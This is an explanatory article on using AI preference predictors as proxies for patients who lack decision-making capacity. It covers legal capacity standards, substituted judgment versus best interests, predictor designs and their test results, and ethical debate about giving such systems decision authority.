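# AI systems as proxies for people who lack decision-making capacity

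## How decisions are made for people who cannot decide

A person in a coma cannot agree to an operation, and a person with advanced dementia may be unable to choose a care home or manage a bank account. When such a decision cannot wait, someone else, called a proxy, makes it. The proxy is usually a relative, but sometimes a friend, a court appointee or a doctor. Over the past decade or so, researchers have proposed computer systems that would estimate what the person would have chosen, and a few writers have suggested giving such a system the authority to decide. These proposals adopt much of the framework that law and medical ethics developed for human proxies, including its standards for who needs a proxy and how a proxy should decide. Most of the writing concerns medical treatment, though courts and families face the same problem with money and where a person should live.

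### Capacity belongs to a decision and a time

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision when it has to be made. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity in relation to a "matter" if they cannot make a decision about it at "the material time" because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The Act does not allow anyone to infer a lack of capacity merely from a person's age, appearance or medical condition.

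The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes four abilities that most accounts of the test require. Understanding means grasping the relevant facts. Appreciation means recognising that those facts apply to oneself. A man who can repeat everything his doctor said about heart failure, but insists against all the evidence that his own heart is healthy, has understanding but not appreciation. Reasoning means comparing the options and their consequences in light of what one cares about. The person must also be able to express a choice, even if only by blinking. Some people with locked-in syndrome, who are awake but almost completely paralysed, have the first three abilities but cannot express a choice. The English statute lists slightly different abilities (understanding, retaining, weighing and communicating), and a person who can retain the information only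 for a short time may still pass.

The test for capacity applies to a particular decision, so a person can pass it for one decision and fail it for another on the same day. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model statute that US states may adopt, comes with an example. A woman knows that she wants her adult child to make her medical decisions and that signing a form will bring this about, but she cannot understand the risks and benefits of the treatments on offer. She may therefore lack the capacity to choose a treatment but still have the capacity to appoint her child to decide for her.

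Capacity can also be lost and regained. If an infection makes a patient delirious and then clears, the finding of incapacity lapses under the model Act, and clinicians must presume that she can decide until someone examines her again. A person who can reach a decision with help, known as supported decision-making, also has capacity and does not need a proxy.

Under the Act, one qualified professional can normally find that a person lacks capacity, but must examine her in her present condition. If she objects, a second professional usually has to confirm the finding. If she is asking for life-sustaining treatment and the finding would be used to withhold it, a court must decide whether she has capacity.

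In practice, clinicians often misjudge capacity. *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity* (2026) cites research in which 26% of medical inpatients lacked capacity and clinicians recognised this in only 42% of them. It also cites evidence that physicians commonly treat capacity as all or nothing. Any system that starts work once a clinician has recorded a lack of capacity will inherit these mistakes, however well it performs afterwards.

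### How often the situation arises

Roughly a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when a key medical decision comes up, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026). *Who Decides When a Patient Can't?* (DeMartino, Dudzinski and colleagues, 2017) gives higher estimates of close to 40% of adult medical inpatients and more than 90% of adults in some intensive care units. For nursing homes, the National Academies' *Clinician-Patient Communication and Advance Care Planning* reports estimates from 44% to 69% of residents.

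The most widely cited figure on incapacity among older people near the end of life comes from Silveira, Kim and Langa (2010), in *Advance directives and outcomes of surrogate decision making before death*. They studied 3,746 people who had died at 60 or older between 2000 and 2006, using a long-running US survey in which other people answered on behalf of the dead. Of the people studied, 42.5% had needed a decision about their treatment before death, and 70.3% of that group had lacked the capacity to make it. Other writers tend to quote only the 70%, but those who lacked capacity when a decision was needed made up about 30% of the whole sample. Dutch figures in *Knowledge Gaps in End-of-Life Care and Planning Options Among Older Adults* show limited capacity in 27% of people a month before death and in 67% during the final week.

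### Who decides instead

The preferred proxy is one the person chose. An adult with capacity can sign a power of attorney that names an appointed agent to make decisions if they lose capacity. This is one form of advance directive, a document that states a person's treatment wishes, names an appointed agent, or does both. DeMartino and colleagues report that only 20% to 29% of the US population has completed one.

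When a person has not appointed an agent, many legal systems turn to a default surrogate, a relative or friend chosen according to a ranking set by law. The model Act begins with anyone the person has identified informally, then moves to the spouse or domestic partner, adult children and parents (who rank equally), a cohabiting partner, siblings, and grandchildren and grandparents. A friend who has shown special care for the person and knows their values ranks near the bottom. The Uniform Law Commission meant the ranking to match what most people would want, but acknowledges in its comments that it will fit some families badly. DeMartino and colleagues found that state laws varied widely as of March 2016. Of 51 jurisdictions, 41 provided for default surrogates, and 35 had a mandatory ranking for at least some decisions.

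A guardian is a proxy whom a court appoints and supervises. Some places use other titles, such as conservator or deputy. After someone petitions the court, a judge hears evidence and decides whether the person needs a guardian and for what. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guardianship* describes a trend towards limited orders, which remove only the rights that the person cannot exercise. A guardian's powers can extend beyond medicine to the person's home, contracts and property. Courts are slow, so default surrogate laws exist partly so that families can avoid them. But an available guardian with authority over health care takes priority over any default surrogate.

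An unrepresented person has no appointed agent, available relative or guardian. Some US states then let a physician, a group of physicians or a hospital ethics committee decide. Utah's version of the model Act, as published by Justia, lets the clinician in charge designate a willing physician to decide for a patient in a health-care institution.

In England and Wales, if a person has no appointed agent or court deputy, their clinicians and carers may act if they reasonably believe that doing so is in the person's best interests. They must consult the family where practicable, but there is no ranked list of relatives who may decide, and a daughter or husband has no power to decide simply by being next of kin.

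### Two standards for deciding

The substituted judgment standard requires a proxy to choose as the person would have chosen, while the best interests standard requires the proxy to choose what is best for the person.

Courts have long used substituted judgment in disputes about money. Frolik (2007), in *Is a Guardian the Alter Ego of the Ward?*, traces it to an English case of 1816, in which a court let a guardian pay a person's surplus income to needy relatives because the person would have done the same if of sound mind. Frolik finds this a strange kind of loyalty. Someone who is unconscious and dying gains nothing from a gift to a cousin. The payment makes sense only if a proxy must follow the person's former wishes even when the person doesn't benefit.

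In American law and much of medical ethics, the two standards are applied in order, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* calls the orthodox view. The proxy follows the person's instructions if there are any. If there are none, the proxy reconstructs the choice from the person's past decisions and values, and falls back on best interests when too little is known. For someone who has never had capacity, there is no earlier choice to reconstruct, so best interests applies from the start. This standard can still reflect the individual. If a woman with a lifelong intellectual disability loves dancing, a treatment that would end her dancing would take away something that a generic patient would not lose.

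English law uses the best interests standard throughout, and requires the proxy to consider the person's past and present wishes, along with beliefs and values that would have influenced the choice. In the leading Supreme Court case, *Aintree v James* (2013), the judges wanted the test to include "a strong element of 'substituted judgement'", as *The Islamic faith and best interests* recounts, but added that a patient's wishes need not prevail. An earlier judgment, quoted in *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and best Interests*, held more bluntly that the decision must rest on best interests "and not on what P would have decided", where P is the patient. *Can 'Best Interests' derail the trolley?* calls the opposition between best interests and substituted judgement a false dichotomy. For many patients that is probably right, since giving people what they care about is a large part of doing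 them good. The two standards conflict when a person's known wishes seem to go against her present welfare.

In an invented case of that kind, a stroke leaves a woman of 78 unable to swallow safely or to follow a conversation about her treatment. Her doctors expect her to need help with everything for the rest of her life, and without a feeding tube she will die. She wrote no advance directive. Years ago, after visiting a friend in a nursing home, she told her daughter more than once that she would never want a tube to keep her alive if she could not look after herself. She now seems comfortable. She smiles when her daughter comes in, and she likes to have the radio on.

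If the daughter applies substituted judgment, she asks what her mother would say if she could understand her situation for an hour. Her mother's old remarks suggest she would refuse the tube. A proxy who applies a generic best interests test sees a woman who has little pain and shows some pleasure, and will probably accept the tube. Under the English test, both the remarks and the smiles count, and the answer depends on how much weight each gets. *When 'Sanctity of Life' and 'Self-Determination' clash* points out that the statute does not fix those weights. Judges have worked them out case by case.

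The daughter may also be wrong about her mother. A remark made after one upsetting visit is weak evidence of what her mother would want in a different illness. Proxies misjudge the patient's preference about a third of the time in studies that give both of them hypothetical scenarios. Predicting patients' preferences might reduce these errors. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that many of these decisions have no medically superior answer and depend on how the patient would trade length of life against its quality.

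Better prediction would not settle one dispute, however. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that once a person can no longer act out of conviction or a sense of self, her earlier wishes govern. Agnieszka Jaworska replied that a person who can still value things, even if she is too confused to pursue them, keeps her authority over how others treat her, and that a proxy should help her get what she values now. If the woman with the stroke still values her daughter's visits, Jaworska's view favours the tube. A perfect prediction of what she would have said before the stroke would not refute this view, because Jaworska denies that the earlier choice should be final.

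### The ladder of roles for an AI system

An AI system could be used at several points in this process, and the proposals differ mostly in how much they leave to the human proxy. The table shows five possible roles, from least to most powerful, using the same invented patient for each.

| Role | What happens in the feeding-tube case | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and summarising what the person said | The daughter receives passages from medical notes and letters in which her mother spoke about tubes or nursing homes | The daughter |
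| Predicting a choice | The daughter receives an estimate, say 70%, that her mother would refuse the tube | The daughter |
| Recommending a choice | The daughter receives advice for or against the tube | The daughter |
| Deciding unless a human objects | The clinical team acts on the system's output unless the daughter objects | The system, if nobody objects |
| Deciding alone | The clinical team acts on the system's output | The system |

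A prediction is a claim about the patient that could in principle be true or false. Turning it into a recommendation also requires a standard for deciding and a view about which mistake is worse. Suppose that the standard is substituted judgment, and that wrongly withholding the tube is three times as bad as wrongly placing it, because death is irreversible and doctors can remove a tube later. If *p* is the probability that she would refuse, withholding is better only when *p* is greater than 3(1 − *p*), that is, above 75%. If the system estimated *p* at 70%, it would recommend the tube even though she would probably have refused it. Someone has to choose the factor of three, and a proxy who sees only the recommendation will not know about that choice.

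The best-known proposal, a preference predictor that Annette Rid and David Wendler set out in 2014, covers more than one of these roles. Rid and Wendler described three ways to use it, which Funer and Hempeler summarise. It could help clinicians and the proxy discuss the decision. It could also supply a "weak default", which clinicians follow unless the proxy objects, or a "strong default", which gives way only to a compelling reason to think that the prediction conflicts with the patient's values. Wendler gave an example of the weak default in an interview with Stacey Kusterbeck, in which the clinician tells the family that the tool predicts the patient would not want dialysis, and that the team plans to act on this unless the family has reason to believe otherwise. He hopes that relatives who are unsure could rely on the tool and not feel wholly responsible for the outcome.

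Under both defaults, the AI system decides unless a human objects. The daughter can overrule it under the weak default by saying no, but under the strong default she has to win an argument, at a bad moment in her life, with a system whose workings she may not understand.

Fewer proposals would let a system decide alone. Funer and Hempeler describe one that builds on Camillo Lamanna and Lauren Byrne's "autonomy algorithm", a machine-learning system that would use health records and social media to estimate whether a patient would consent. If the patient has no legally authorised proxy, the algorithm would have the authority to decide, rather than family members.

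An AI proxy is an AI system whose output settles the decision rather than informing a human proxy. On the ladder, a system becomes an AI proxy at the fourth role, where it decides unless a human objects. This role differs from recommending in what happens when the human does not respond. If the daughter does nothing after receiving a recommendation, there is still no decision and the doctors have to come back to her, but if she does nothing under a default, her mother goes without the tube. The default gives the same result even if she never reads the message, although a daughter who thinks hard about it and agrees has in some sense decided for herself. A system that only recommends can also become an AI proxy in practice, whatever the hospital's policy calls it, if a busy clinician accepts every recommendation.

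## How AI systems predict a patient's choices, and how they have done in tests

Most patients have not recorded a choice for the exact situation that arises, so a preference predictor has to estimate the choice from other evidence. The oldest design uses survey answers from people who resemble the patient. Three newer designs use the patient's own writing, answers to sample dilemmas, or a long interview about the patient's life. Where researchers have tested these designs, the participants still had capacity, because someone who has lost it usually cannot say whether a prediction was right.

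### Survey answers from similar people

Rid and Wendler proposed the population predictor, which the literature calls a PPP or P3, in 2014. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes how it would work. Researchers would ask a large and preferably random sample of the public which treatments they would want in various hypothetical medical situations, and record facts such as age, gender and insurance status. They would then use a statistical model to find which facts go with which answers. When someone who never took the survey loses capacity, a clinician could enter the same facts about that person and get a prediction of which treatments they would want, with a level of confidence.

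Logistic regression is a common way to do the statistical step. It gives each fact a positive or negative number and adds the numbers up. The total is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the patient wants the treatment. For example, an invented patient, a 79-year-old retired bus driver with severe pneumonia, may need a ventilator. The model starts at 0.5 for an average respondent, subtracts 0.4 for his age, adds 0.3 because he is religious, and adds 0.4 because he was in good health until last week. The total is 0.8, and 1/(1 + *e*^−0.8) is about 0.69, so the model puts the chance that he wants the ventilator at 69%. This figure describes a group of respondents with the same facts, about 69% of whom said yes. The model cannot determine whether the bus driver belongs with them or with the other 31%.

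In 2025, Starke and colleagues built the first population predictor to use machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), from the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine at the Technical University of Munich, presents the work. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a large European survey of older people to predict whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained three models for situations in which different information is available. The simplest used only demographic facts that a hospital might know about a stranger. The second used information that a health record would probably contain, and the third used richer information about the individual's preferences.

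The researchers used fivefold cross-validation to test the models on people they had not learned from. They divided the participants into five groups, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. The best mean accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners at the same task.

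With 1,811 people, chance would move that figure by only about two points in either direction, so the result is reliable for this question and population. How impressive it is depends on how many Swiss people want CPR. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* found that 58.6% did, based on 1,430 answers from the 2019/2020 round of the survey. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* found 65.2%, based on 1,469 answers and statistical weighting. A rule that predicted "yes" for everybody would be right about 59% to 65% of the time. If Starke's participants answered in similar proportions, the best model improved on that rule by 5 to 12 points.

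The partners were also fairly easy to outperform. In *I Wish I Knew*, which covers 667 people from the Swiss survey, people scored an average of 1.9 out of 3 for knowing their partner's treatment preferences.

Survey answers may also be a poor target for prediction. Only 9.3% of the Swiss respondents knew that a 70-year-old whose heart stops outside hospital is very unlikely to survive to discharge after CPR. Those who knew were about 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR, after adjustment for social, regional and health factors. A model trained on such data learns to predict what people say when they are mistaken about the treatment. A survey could support predictions of what a patient would choose after a proper explanation only if it explained the odds of survival before asking.

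A population predictor can also make errors that its overall accuracy doesn't reveal. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) gives the example of do-not-resuscitate orders, which instruct staff not to attempt CPR. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have one, partly because of differences in values and partly because of mistrust of hospitals. A model trained on hospital records could learn that being Black predicts a wish for resuscitation without any information about why. Forcing the model to recommend these orders equally often for every group would not fix this, because it would override differences in values as well as the effects of mistrust.

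Ahmad also suggests that training should penalise a wrong prediction that someone would refuse CPR more heavily than a wrong prediction that they would accept it. This is the same kind of choice as the factor of three in the feeding-tube case, but the developer makes it before any patient arrives, so even an estimate given on its own already favours treatment.

### A language model trained on the person's own writing

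The personalised predictor, or P4, would use material about one individual instead of the survey. Earp and colleagues proposed it in 2024, partly to answer critics who objected to judging a person by the preferences of others. Developers would start with a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. They would then fine-tune it, which means training it further on the much smaller collection of material about the person. The model would keep its general language ability, but its output would become more like the person's own.

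The collection could include emails, blog posts, social media activity, automatically transcribed conversations with doctors, and past treatment decisions from health records. People could also fill in questionnaires while waiting for an appointment, or work through trade-offs in a phone app, which might reveal values they could not easily put into words. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude material, such as posts more than ten years old that no longer reflect their views. Developers could give some material more weight by repeating it more often during training, so that a medical questionnaire counts for more than a shopping history.

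If the person left few records, developers could also train the predictor on answers relatives give after the person loses capacity. The predictor would then reproduce some of the relatives' mistakes, which it was supposed to correct. Alternatively, developers could start with a model already trained on population surveys, so that general patterns fill the gaps in the person's record.

Earp and colleagues want a finished P4 to predict more than a yes or no. It would also estimate how certain the patient is about each preference and how the patient would like others to make the decision, including how much say the family should have. Its predictions would differ for two women who both mildly prefer to avoid surgery if one cares a great deal that her husband has the last word and the other has no wish to involve him.

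Evidence about an individual can reverse a prediction based on survey features. Suppose the bus driver once emailed his brother, after a friend's long stay in intensive care, that he would hate to end up with a machine breathing for him. Suppose also that someone who would refuse a ventilator is four times as likely to have written this as someone who would accept one. The bus driver's survey features put the odds that he wants the ventilator at *e*^0.8, or about 2.23 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the email divides those odds by four, to 0.56 to 1, which is a probability of about 36%. On the log-odds scale, the calculation is 0.8 − ln 4 = −0.59.

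The prediction depends on the factor of four, and nobody knows what that factor should be. With a factor of two, the probability would be 53% and the prediction would still favour the ventilator. To measure the factor, researchers would need the private emails of many people whose wishes about ventilators they also knew. The method can also count the same evidence twice. If he had sent his sister much the same message that evening, dividing by four again would lower the probability to 12%, even though the same upsetting visit prompted both emails.

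A fine-tuned language model does not show this calculation. Training adjusts a very large number of internal values to make text like the bus driver's more probable, and the weight of any one email cannot be read from those values. His brother has the email and could show it to the doctors without using a model. The stronger argument for a model is that it could draw on thousands of weaker remarks that no relative would have time to read, but the weight of those remarks is also the hardest to check.

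So far the evidence for this design is mostly indirect. Three of the P4's proposers had earlier fine-tuned a language model on their own academic publications, and it seemed to pick up their style and ways of arguing. Other researchers fine-tuned a model on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and it gave answers convincingly similar to his on questions he had not addressed in the training material. Both models were trained on unusually good material, written by people whose work involves publishing arguments. A model that can sound like Dennett on consciousness may also still be unable to predict whether he would accept dialysis. In April 2026, Earp and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

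They cited the Swiss models as an early success for a predictor like theirs, and noted the irony that two of the people behind those models, Starke and Jox, had earlier called hopes for the P4 overly optimistic. But Starke and Jox had doubted language models in particular, because these sometimes give inconsistent answers and change their moral judgments when someone rewords the question. The Swiss models learned from structured survey data by other methods, so their success is not evidence against that doubt.

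The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raised the related problem that irrelevant features of a prompt, such as politeness and word choice, can change a model's output, which makes it unclear which of several answers counts as the model's prediction. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can combine the results of many differently worded prompts, that the people entering questions can be trained, and that humans are prone to the same effects. These replies are reasonable, but they don't establish how large the problem is in medical predictions. Earp and colleagues also defend the P4 by setting a low bar. Their 2024 paper put the accuracy of human proxies close to chance, but the commonly cited figure is about two thirds, so a P4 that only just beat chance would be less accurate than many relatives.

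### A language model shown answers to sample dilemmas

Few-shot prompting is easier than fine-tuning a separate model for every patient. The person answers a set of sample dilemmas in advance, and those answers are put into the prompt of an ordinary language model, which is asked to answer a new dilemma as that person would. The model is not retrained, so it has to find the pattern in the examples.

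Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested this idea with decisions about strangers. In an earlier experiment, 132 people had each decided 40 cases in which two patients needed the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol use and number of dependants. For every participant, the researchers gave each language model 20 of the decisions and asked it to predict the other 20. For comparison, they also ran each language model without the examples and fitted two simple statistical models to the same 20 decisions.

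| Model | Accuracy without the person's answers | Accuracy with 20 of the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Decision tree fitted to the person | – | 76.6% |
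| Small neural network fitted to the person | – | 82.4% |

Four of the eight language models improved with the examples and four got worse, and the average accuracy of all eight stayed between 58% and 59%. The small neural network reached 82.4% with the same information, so the 20 answers contained a good deal about how each person decides that the language models failed to use.

The task favored the simple models. It described each kidney patient with three numbers, so a fitted model only had to estimate how much each number mattered to the participant. Real treatment decisions can rarely be reduced to three numbers, and a predictor that has to interpret a discharge letter or a remark about a nursing home must be able to process language. The language models in the test are also old by the standards of late 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the newest of them, gained almost six points from the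 examples, so current models may well do better. Any language model should still be compared with a simple fitted one before it is trusted, since the fitted one takes almost no resources to build and run.

Dickerson and colleagues also tried fine-tuning. They pooled 30 decisions from each participant, 3,960 in all, trained four open language models on them, and tested the models on each participant's last ten decisions. The accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58.0% to 76.7%. But the training data did not identify who had made each decision, so the models learned what the group tends to choose in kidney dilemmas and in effect became population predictors.

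Fitting a small neural network to each person separately, instead of training it on the pooled decisions, raised its score from 76.6% to 82.4%. The same change did not help decision trees, which scored 77.6% with pooled data and 76.6% with individual data. These comparisons are rough because the tests used different numbers of decisions.

When the researchers reversed the order of the two kidney candidates in a set of 14 cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in about a third of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro changed none. Sharadin had worried about this kind of sensitivity. Participants often chose to flip a coin when they had that option, but the language models hardly ever did before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the models chose the coin more often, but more than 60% of their coin flips fell on cases that the human had decided, and they missed more than three quarters of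 the cases in which the human had wanted the coin. A patient who is torn between two treatments may want her family to decide, and a predictor that reports a firm choice misrepresents her.

A project at the National University of Singapore is building its predictions from a person's answers to dilemmas about their own care. According to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the system takes a user through structured scenarios and learns how much weight they give to longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others, and how those weights shift with the circumstances. It then suggests a treatment in a new scenario, shows which values led to the suggestion, and points out where the user's answers conflict. This gives relatives reasons they can dispute, rather than only a percentage.

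NUS Medicine reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. It does not say how many participants or decisions this covers, and agreement in 13 out of 15 cases would give the same figure. The figure may also not measure how well the prototype predicts choices. If participants saw its suggestion before giving their own view, some may have been persuaded by it. A test of prediction would need to record their answers first.

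Researchers have also tested GPT-4 on the choices of synthetic patients, whose preferences come from a written profile. Such a test can establish that a model follows a stated set of values when it picks a treatment, which is useful to know before trying it on people, but it can't measure how well the model predicts a real person's choices, because a synthetic patient has no preferences beyond the profile and never makes an unexpected choice.

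### A language model built from a long interview

A developer can record a person talking at length instead of asking fixed questions. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, asking about their lives and opinions and following up on their answers. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model the full transcript and told it to answer new questions as that person would. The participants had answered the same questions themselves, including many from a standard survey of American social attitudes, and did so again two weeks later.

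Earp and colleagues cite this work as showing an accuracy of about 85%, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers. The 85% is a ratio. The simulations matched participants' survey answers about 69% of the time, participants matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, and 69 is 85% of 81. Dividing this way makes sense for measuring how much of what is predictable about a person a model has captured. But a proxy who hears "85% accurate" will expect about one error in seven answers, when the raw error rate was closer to one in three.

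The interview remains the most promising source of evidence for a personalised predictor, because it captures reasons and experiences that a demographic profile leaves out, and two hours is realistic for someone with early dementia or a serious diagnosis. But the survey dealt mostly with social and political attitudes, and many people who have thought about taxes or religion and discussed them with others have never considered a feeding tube. Earp and colleagues think it reasonable to expect the predictive ability to carry over to medicine after suitable research, though the interview would probably have to cover illness and dependence directly.

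### Proxies with and without the model

Most of these tests leave out the proxy, who would receive the prediction. Thiha and colleagues (August 2026) included proxies by studying 12 patient-proxy pairs. Their model matched the patients' choices 81.7% of the time, compared with 55.0% for proxies working alone and 61.7% for proxies who had seen the model's output.

Those percentages are consistent with 49, 33 and 37 correct answers out of 60, which would be five decisions for each pair. Treating the 60 answers as independent gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 70% to 89% for the model, 42% to 67% for unaided proxies and 49% to 73% for proxies with the model's output. The true intervals are wider because answers from the same pair tend to be correlated. A patient with unusual views, or a proxy who barely knows the patient, affects all five of that pair's answers.

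Even so, the model probably did outperform the unaided proxies for these 12 pairs, since a gap of 16 answers out of 60 is hard to attribute to chance. The evidence that seeing the model's output helped proxies is weaker, because they improved by only four answers. If the same proxies answered both times, one person changing four answers could account for the whole improvement. Reliably detecting a true improvement of that size in a simple comparison of two separate groups would require around 850 independent answers from each.

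The proxies did not follow the model much, and closed only a quarter of the gap between their own accuracy and the model's. They may have distrusted it or had other reasons for thinking it was wrong, but 12 pairs are too few to tell which. If larger studies find the same, a very accurate predictor will do little good as long as it only informs a human proxy, and its advocates will be tempted to give it more authority. The sample is also far too small to support an accuracy figure for patients in general, or for any particular illness or community.

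A better test would recruit patients who are close to losing capacity. Earp and colleagues suggest predicting these patients' choices only from data that existed beforehand, then comparing the predictions with what the patients say shortly before they lose capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. Such a study would be slow, and many participants would die during it, but it would show whether a model that does well with healthy volunteers also does well with people facing incapacity.

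### Harborview and the state of clinical use

The project that has come closest to hospital use is in Seattle. Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, whom the University of Washington lists as a postdoctoral scholar at Harborview Medical Center, works on what he calls AI surrogates. Ars Technica reported on the project in October 2025. The systems he describes would use health records, earlier treatment choices, doctors' notes, data from wearable devices and recorded conversations to estimate what a patient would want, with resuscitation as the main example.

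Ahmad's paper from the same month is an ethical analysis that reports no test of a model but sets conditions for a system used in a hospital. The system would have to explain its estimate to families in plain language, and a clinician should be able to check which evidence counted most, such as an earlier refusal of a ventilator. Anyone who disputed an estimate could ask for human review, preferably by an ethics committee. The system would also have to record the date of each piece of evidence, because people often change their minds as an illness progresses. Ahmad calls the failure to do so the "frozen self" error. If the bus driver had written his email at 50 and later come through a week on a ventilator without regret, a system that did not record the email's date would be making this error.

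In October 2025, Ahmad wrote that no such system was in clinical use, for ethical and technical reasons. Little published since then suggests this has changed. The P4's proposers were still working on their prototype in April 2026, and NUS Medicine describes its system as a proof of concept. None of these projects has reported using a prediction in treating a patient who lacked capacity.

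## The case for giving AI predictions to a human proxy

In the most developed proposal for using preference predictors, clinicians give the prediction to the patient's proxy, who weighs it alongside everything else and makes the decision. Annette Rid and David Wendler, who proposed the population predictor, now argue for this approach together with Brian Earp, Julian Savulescu and other supporters of the personalised version.

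Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, start their argument from the patient's values. They would use a predictor of the patient's preferences only when it is unclear both what the patient would want and which treatment would serve the patient's clinical interests.

In 2026 Earp and colleagues agreed with one of their critics that a predictor should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if panic or phobia would have led the patient to choose something else. For example, a man who refused every injection because he feared needles should still receive intravenous drugs once he is unconscious. This refinement is sensible, but it makes predictors harder to test. Researchers have so far counted a prediction as correct when it matches what a participant chose, so a system that properly corrected for a phobia would score worse.

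The next premise is that proxies often misjudge what the patient would want and find the task distressing. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) puts proxies' accuracy in hypothetical scenarios at 54% to 68%, where guessing would give 50%. Proxies who had talked with the patient beforehand predicted no better, and neither did proxies who received information about the prognosis and a guided exercise on the patient's values. The paper also cites research in which a third of proxies in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, including nearly 82% of those who had made end-of-life decisions. Some of that distress must come from the illness or death itself, and a prediction would not remove that part.

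A prediction is supposed to help by adding evidence. Suppose the daughter in the feeding-tube case judges correctly two thirds of the time, a predictor is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They would agree in about 57% of cases, and when they agreed they would be right about 82% of the time. When they disagreed, the predictor would be right only 54% of the time. Agreement would give the daughter good reason to stop agonising, while disagreement would be a reason to reread her mother's letters or ring an old friend. Even a predictor no more accurate than the daughter would help in this way. The real benefit would be smaller, because the daughter and the predictor would often rely on the same remarks and make the same mistakes.

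Rid and Wendler also hope that predictions will reduce family conflict. In 2024 Earp and colleagues opened their proposal with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree strongly about what she would have wanted. A prediction would give them something to discuss besides each other's memories, but the side it contradicted might reject it.

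The last premise is that a human stays responsible. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of Earp's co-authors, told Kusterbeck that the AI "need not be followed blindly". The 2026 version of the proposal would let families decline to use the predictor unless the patient was known to have wanted it. Families would receive counselling on how it works, and hospital policy would keep them and the medical team responsible for the decision.

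Some supporters go further. Howard and colleagues, including Wendler, suggest that clinicians could use the prediction as a weak default that takes effect if the family stays silent. The premises above support giving the daughter a prediction, but they do not show that her silence should count as consent to it.

### Predictions in best-interests decisions

Critics of population predictors argue that it is disrespectful to decide for a patient based on what similar people want. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) grant even an implausibly strong version of this objection and reply that predictors could still support best-interests decisions. The reply makes sense because only a substituted judgment is meant to reproduce the patient's own choice, so evidence about that particular patient matters most there. Doctors routinely use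 evidence from other people to work out what would be good for one patient.

Weissglass and colleagues expect predictors to improve the accuracy, consistency and speed of best-interests decisions, especially in intensive care, where such decisions are common. They call this use a "safe harbour", a relatively uncontroversial area in which developers could work on the open technical questions.

A predictor can help in this way only if preferences are a good guide to welfare. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) notes that the best-interests standard often treats a person's preferences as strong evidence of what is good for them. But people's preferences about conditions they have never experienced are weaker evidence. A physician in a German survey by Benzinger, Epping and colleagues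 (2024), *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, warned that many healthy people cannot imagine living with a disability, while disabled people often report a good quality of life and want every available treatment.

A predictor trained on healthy people's answers could underestimate how much a disabled patient values their life. For best-interests decisions, developers would do better to ask people who live with a condition how they rate their own lives. The surveys behind existing population predictors don't provide that data, so relying on those predictors for best-interests decisions is less safe than it may seem.

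### What proxies, patients and physicians think

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had made at least one medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. Twenty-one would support using a predictor if it made proxies more accurate, ten strongly and eleven moderately. Several described it as a starting point for their own thinking. Others said it would remind proxies that their job is to work out what the patient would want. One woman, who was deciding for her husband of more than 60 years, found it reassuring that other people had contributed to the tool, because it meant "you're not alone in this mess".

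Their support was conditional, with 24 of the 26 saying that the proxy should decide whether and how to use the predictor. Some feared that hospitals would otherwise use it to deny costly care. The paper is inconsistent about why five people opposed the idea. According to its abstract, all five based decisions on the patient's best interests and had no use for a prediction of the patient's choice, but the results give that reason for only two. Clinicians picked the participants from people they knew and left out anyone who might find the interview too stressful, so the sample probably excludes the proxies who suffer most.

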